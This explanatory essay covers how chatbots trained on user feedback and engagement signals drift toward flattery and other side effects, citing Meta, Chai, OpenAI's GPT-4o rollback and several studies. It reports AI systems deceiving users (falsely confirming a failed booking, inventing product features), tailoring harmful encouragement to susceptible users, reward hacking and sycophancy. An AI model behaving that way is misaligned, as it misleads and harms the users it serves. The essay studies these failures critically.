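A company that runs a chatbot judges what people want from their quick reactions and their behavior. A thumbs-up is a stated opinion, though the user may have formed it in a second. When the user sends another message or comes back the next day, the company can treat that as a revealed preference. Companies that used these signals to shape their chatbots got more of whatever they rewarded, but in two cases they also got behavior they didn't want. One chatbot kept saying goodbye, and another flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

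### From a heart to a different answer

To build a chatbot, a company first trains a language model on a vast amount of text, then on examples of good answers. User feedback can enter at the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Users can't supply all these scores, because they never see most of the answers the chatbot writes in training. The company therefore builds a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers, and trains the chatbot to write answers that score higher.

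*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Users can hold a finger on a message to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers collected a million answers, with the conversations before them, and labelled each answer by whether it had a heart. They made sure that a tenth did, so that the reward model had enough examples to learn from. The model learned to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart, even if no user had seen it. In training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the one with the highest estimate to update the chatbot.

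Since 99.9% of messages get no heart, a label of 0 doesn't mean that the user disliked the answer. The reward model learns what distinguishes the messages that get a heart from the rest, which may be the quality of the answer or the reader's mood.

A company can use a user's next message in the same way, labeling an answer 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if not. The reward model then learns to predict whether the conversation will continue.

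Meta and OpenAI both combine user feedback with other scores. Suppose the teacher asks a chatbot to check a speech about the school cuts, and the speech overstates their size. One possible answer points out the mistake, and another calls the speech powerful. In a simplified scheme:

score = quality as paid raters would judge it + (weight of feedback × probability of a thumbs-up)

The correction scores 0.8 for quality and has a 30% chance of a thumbs-up. The praise scores 0.6 and has a 70% chance. Each response's total score is its quality plus the chance of a thumbs-up multiplied by a feedback weight. With a weight of 0.2, the correction scores higher, 0.86 to 0.74. The praise scores higher at any weight above 0.5, and at a weight of 1 it leads by 1.30 to 1.10. A company can therefore end up with a flattering chatbot unintentionally, through its choice of weight.

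### What a chatbot can do that a feed can't

A training reward that combines thumbs-up and continued use is almost the same as the sum used to rank a feed, and it has some of the same faults. It relies on the few users who press the buttons, and it includes no measure of whether users regret their use.

But a feed can only choose among existing posts, so it can't show the teacher a post praising her speech unless someone has written one. A language model can write the praise on the spot and fit it to whatever she has just said about herself.

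A chatbot can also change faster than the posts on a social network. Writers there have to notice what does well and adjust, which may take months or years. Meta's training runs took one to two days, and a new version of a chatbot can change its answers to everyone at once.

Prediction errors also matter more in training a chatbot than in ranking a feed. If a feed's model overrates some kind of post, users see more of the existing posts of that kind. If a reward model overrates a phrase, training pushes the chatbot to produce that phrase, even where it makes no sense. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

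### Rewarding longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on Chai Research's app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers used a chatbot far weaker than today's and did not change the chatbot itself. It wrote four replies to each message, and the reward model picked which one the user saw, much as a feed picks a post.

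The researchers tested three reward models on new users over 30 days, comparing them with a version that had no reward model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a different one, and the third whether the user would do both.

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Share of replies users rejected | Users active on day 30 |
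|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Users have to deliberately press a button to ask for a different reply, so this result fits the view that deliberate signals are better evidence of what people value than time spent is. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the first two is likely but not certain.

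Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves. That may be true of many users of an entertainment app. But the study's measures can't separate someone who enjoys an hour with a fictional detective from someone who meant to stop after ten minutes but kept going, which is the distinction drawn in the two-selves model.

### The chatbot that kept saying goodbye

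Han and colleagues at Meta went further and changed the chatbot itself. They trained three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted heart reactions, then randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a reward model trained on paid raters' choices.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
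|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests. The calculation assumes that every answer is independent, but the researchers assigned versions by user, and one user may give several hearts. The larger gain is far too big for this to explain.

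The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training raised hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their results. They also found that the heart model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

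The goodbyes came from a correlation in the data. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. These people were probably rating the conversation before the farewell, but the reward model learned to score the farewell itself highly. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

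A reward for continued conversation would have pushed the chatbot the other way, towards questions that keep people talking. The side effects of training on feedback therefore depend on which action the company rewards, and can be hard to guess in advance. In this case they were easy to spot, because a chatbot that says goodbye too early looks broken. Excessive agreement is harder to spot because it looks like politeness.

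Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When hearts made up a 10-percentage-point larger share of a new user's first-day reactions, the user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, they were 5% higher. But people who were keen on the chatbot from the start may both give more hearts and come back more. The published results of the live test include hearts but not return visits, so we can't tell from them whether getting more hearts led more users to return.

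### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for worse habits than the harmless one Meta's chatbot picked up. They trained models on feedback from users simulated by other AI models. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training and repeatedly updated it on conversations that ended in strong approval or disapproval.

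In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad feedback when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked. In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

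Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users do so. The model still learned to encourage those users, and gave the rest appropriate advice.

Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart and respond accordingly gets all 100. Training on approval therefore favours telling them apart, however small the second group is, provided the training data includes enough of them for the model to learn the difference. Training on paid raters' approval gives a model less opportunity to tailor its answers, because it usually has no information about the individual rater.

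Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced false statements about the booking with attempts to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often showed no change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models scored the same as before training.

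The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to give bad advice when users reward it, but it doesn't measure how often real users do. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, and they describe one setting, in which users had a good experience after taking a harmful step, as unrealistic. In the main experiments, the descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result held without those hints. Real feedback is also much scarcer. If one message in a thousand gets a reaction and one user in fifty is susceptible, a company would need about 50,000 messages to collect one reaction from a susceptible user, assuming susceptible users react as often as everyone else. A large chatbot service handles that many messages very quickly.

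### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

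OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and changed the chatbot's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made the problem worse. This is the same shift as raising the feedback weight in the example of the teacher's speech.

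The company called this an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the new signal. Its accounts therefore indicate that thumbs-up data likely contributed to the flattery, but they don't show how much.

OpenAI had run its usual checks before the release. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

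The A/B test was a poor check for flattery, because OpenAI's tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and then do well in the test.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. In the earlier account, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback.

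### The role of return rates

In its accounts, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but it doesn't say what those patterns showed. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users of the update, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating the user, but by the reporters' account, the metrics outweighed the warning.

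This case counts against the argument that a company can avoid the faults of optimising for clicks by aiming for retention, because the ratings and the return rate both favoured the version that OpenAI withdrew days later. Nobody ran a test of several months, which might have come out differently because people may tire of flattery after seeing a lot of it.

OpenAI had relied on such signals before the April update. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that the company trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them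 could make the model unsafe.

The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included the version the company had gone back to. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases are why the dispute over GPT-4o went beyond an irritating tone, though they don't show that the chatbot caused the crises, much less that training on feedback did.

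Some people still wanted to keep the model. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests. When the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). One man quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* said it had talked him out of suicide. Protesting and paying take more effort than pressing a button, so they are better evidence than a thumbs-up of what these users want. But they don't show whether the model was good for them, and The Decoder also reports that OpenAI officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

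### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI still treats one engagement metric, retention, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

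Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That goal gives teams a reason to favour whichever version brings people back, as HH did, but it doesn't contradict the August statement, since a company can pursue daily users by making a better product.

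Written rules against flattery give limited protection. Fortune reported during the April episode that OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. But the company's launch process had no test for whether models followed those rules.

Tests of finished models are better evidence of change. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers at two universities found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found a later model less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These tests measure only the models' behavior, so they don't show whether OpenAI gave user feedback less weight or offset it with something else.

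Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a measure of sycophancy that doesn't depend on users' ratings. In a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, an automatic classifier judged whether Claude held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures come from Anthropic's own classifier, and they don't show which signals the company uses in training.

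Han and colleagues list user retention, along with trust, among the signals that Meta could train on next. They warn that retention is hard to model because a user's decision to come back next week seldom depends on one answer.

### Why companies still want user feedback

Paid raters follow a company's guidelines to judge answers to other people's questions. Han and colleagues argue that raters' priorities may not match those of ordinary users. A user who bakes a cake from a recipe knows whether it rose, which a rater can't tell by checking that the recipe reads well.

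Negative feedback seems especially useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Chai, where 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, a reward model that learned to pick out four-star replies barely lengthened conversations (1.2%, within the margin of error), while one that learned to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened them by 9.8%. At Meta, new users who gave a larger share of thumbs-down were less likely to stay.

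Dropping users' ratings wouldn't remove a model's incentive to please whoever scores it. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on raters' judgements learned to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Users also exposed the fault in GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI had gone ahead with the release despite its own testers' doubts, but users' complaints convinced it of the fault within two days.

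Those complaints came in words that people at the company could read and interpret, but a reward model gets only the label. If the teacher gives a thumbs-down to a reply about her speech, the label doesn't show whether the chatbot got the size of the school cuts wrong or told her that she had. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only among answers that already score well for helpfulness. This should rule out a goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but they haven't tested it. The company would also have to rely on its helpfulness score to recognise answers that are honest but unwelcome.

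## Do users give high ratings to AI answers that serve them badly?

A company that uses a helpfulness score to catch flattery is still relying on raters' opinions. Rating an answer is more deliberate than clicking on a post, but in experiments people have given good ratings to answers that made them less willing to apologise or led them to buy the wrong product. The evidence is strongest for personal advice and for claims that users can't check, and much weaker for AI answers in general.

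### Why a deliberate rating can still be unreflective

Suppose the teacher gives a thumbs-up on Monday to the reply that called her speech powerful. On Thursday, a councillor points out that she has overstated the school cuts. She would now rate the reply lower, but the company already has her thumbs-up. She would also have struggled to spot the mistake on Monday, since she had asked the chatbot to check the speech.

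An immediate rating also depends on how well the user expects the advice to turn out, which the chatbot can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. Suppose the right television is worth 1 to a shopper and the wrong one −1. If the assistant convinces him that a television is 90% likely to have the feature he needs, he expects to gain 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 by buying it, and he bases his rating on that. If the television lacks the feature, he ends up with −1. Training on his rating rewards the assistant for raising his expectations, whether or not they are correct.

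### Do raters prefer agreement to truth?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined whether people prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, using data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. The data show which of two answers a person preferred. The researchers described each pair by 23 features and estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful ones.

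Agreement isn't always flattery, however. If the teacher says that her school is losing two posts, and it is, a good answer agrees with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The size and direction of the preference depended on the subject, the validity of the claim, how open the user was and how the raters worked, and in some kinds of conversation people preferred the less validating answer.

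### Advice about a quarrel

People may judge an answer differently when it concerns their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight exchanges with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to approve or disapprove of what they had done.

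Approving replies made people more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

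Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. They also did not seem to notice the flattery. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants were about as likely to mention the chatbot's objectivity when it approved of them as when it disapproved.

These experiments show that people prefer approval to condemnation, which is not quite the same as preferring flattery to candour. In the third experiment, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done, whereas a candid friend might say that someone was right about the money but wrong to raise it at a wedding. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies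 as approval. Participants still rated the disapproving chatbot about 5 out of 7 for quality, judging by the published figures.

The third experiment also leaves unclear how badly the approving chatbot served people, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels and nobody else judged who was at fault. For someone who had done nothing wrong, being less willing to apologise might be a good result. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad advice because outsiders had blamed the poster, although those outsiders had heard only one side. All three experiments measured intentions within minutes of the advice, so they don't show what happened to anyone's friendships.

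### How users rated real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude wrote a user's romantic messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic, which ran the study with outside researchers, estimates that severe cases occur in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

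The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't simply be that people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

Ratings were more mixed when conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or moral judgements in ways that didn't fit their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". But ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

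Nobody in the study rated the same conversation twice, so the ratings don't show that users changed their minds once they saw the consequences. The low ratings came from different conversations, which the researchers often identified by the user's expressions of regret, so we would expect low ratings. The high ratings from users with false beliefs are more informative. These users had apparently not discovered the mistake, so they had no reason to mark the answer down.

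Users also saw only one answer, so the study can't show that they would have chosen it over a better one. A frightened user may have given a thumbs-up because Claude was kind to him, and might have done the same for a kind answer that questioned his suspicions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer the reward model scored highest. Picking from more answers did not substantially change the share of picked answers that took over the user's judgement. Using this reward model would therefore not have corrected the problem, though it would not have made it much worse, as training on raw thumbs-up ratings might.

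### Is heavy use a better sign than a high rating?

A company could track how much people use its chatbot instead of how they rate it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, compared use with loneliness and dependence. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

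People with the engaging voice talked to the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, 42% longer than people with text. The differences in well-being were tiny. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, people with either voice were less lonely than people with text by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics left people lonelier than open-ended ones by 0.03, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. These results are not purely randomised comparisons, because they adjust for time spent, which the voices affected.

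The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the four weeks lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers controlled for how they had started. This is only a correlation. Long conversations may have caused these outcomes, but someone whose marriage broke down during the trial might also have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helped or harmed people overall. It does suggest that a company can't treat extra minutes as a sign that users are doing well.

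Users' answers may also depend on when they are asked. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found in a week-long experiment that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it, and on most days less lonely than a comparison group. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, so the chatbot can't account for the whole drop. A conversation may well relieve loneliness for an evening without making the person less lonely a month later. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of continued chatbot use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

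### Asking again once the outcome is known

Liang and colleagues tested a remedy, collecting feedback after the user has learned how things turned out. They trained two copies of one of Meta's small Llama models as shopping assistants, and a larger AI model played the shopper and judged the service. It judged one assistant as soon as the conversation ended, and the other only after it had learned whether the purchase met the shopper's needs.

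The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among products whose features only the assistant could see. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase.

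The researchers scored each decision from −1 to 1. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
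|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and its users did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The second was more truthful and received almost the same initial ratings, so a company that saw only those ratings would have no reason to prefer it. Once people knew what they had bought, they rated the second assistant more than a point higher, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Its initial ratings were also more informative, because users who were happier with it tended to make better purchases, while satisfaction with the first assistant had no significant relationship to purchase quality.

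A simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. If the simulator never receives what the assistant told the shopper, the assistant can't raise its score by exaggerating. It could still learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for example by recommending a brand that the simulator wrongly treats as reliable.

Shopping is an easy case. It is simple to check whether a television has 8K resolution, and in this experiment the researchers chose the requirement and nobody spent their own money. Training with hindsight also did little to reduce flattery. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

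Advice about a quarrel would be much harder to judge by asking users again later. A man who doesn't apologise may lose a friend over the following year for several reasons, and he can't know whether an apology would have saved the friendship. Going back to the Claude users who adopted false beliefs would help only if they had since discovered the truth.

### Surveys, hindsight and expert review

A longer satisfaction survey doesn't solve the problem if people answer it right after the conversation, as participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on disputes. The study of imagined disputes took 12 minutes, and the study of real ones took 20.

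Liang and colleagues paid each participant $1.10 for about five minutes, during which the participant rated the assistant both before and after learning the outcome. Ratings made in hindsight are therefore cheap to collect when researchers invent the outcome. With a real purchase, the company would have to wait until customers had used the product, then contact them again and persuade them to answer. Those who replied might be mainly customers with complaints.

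Simulation avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues generated 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A full set took more than two days to produce, with the AI judge running on four graphics processors. Paying people $1.10 per comparison would cost about $12,000 for the same number. In all ten scenarios checked, the AI judge preferred the same assistant as most of the human participants, though ten is a small sample.

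Expert review suits answers that the user can't check but someone else can, such as advice about a dose, which a doctor could check. An expert could also have caught the false claims about televisions before anyone bought one. Expert review would probably be the most expensive of these methods, though the price depends on the field. At $60 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, 11,000 comparisons would cost $110,000. A company could spend less by having experts check a small sample, chosen from the subjects where mistakes do the most damage. For a quarrel between friends, though, the expert would know only what the user had told the chatbot, and couldn't judge how much the friendship mattered to the user.
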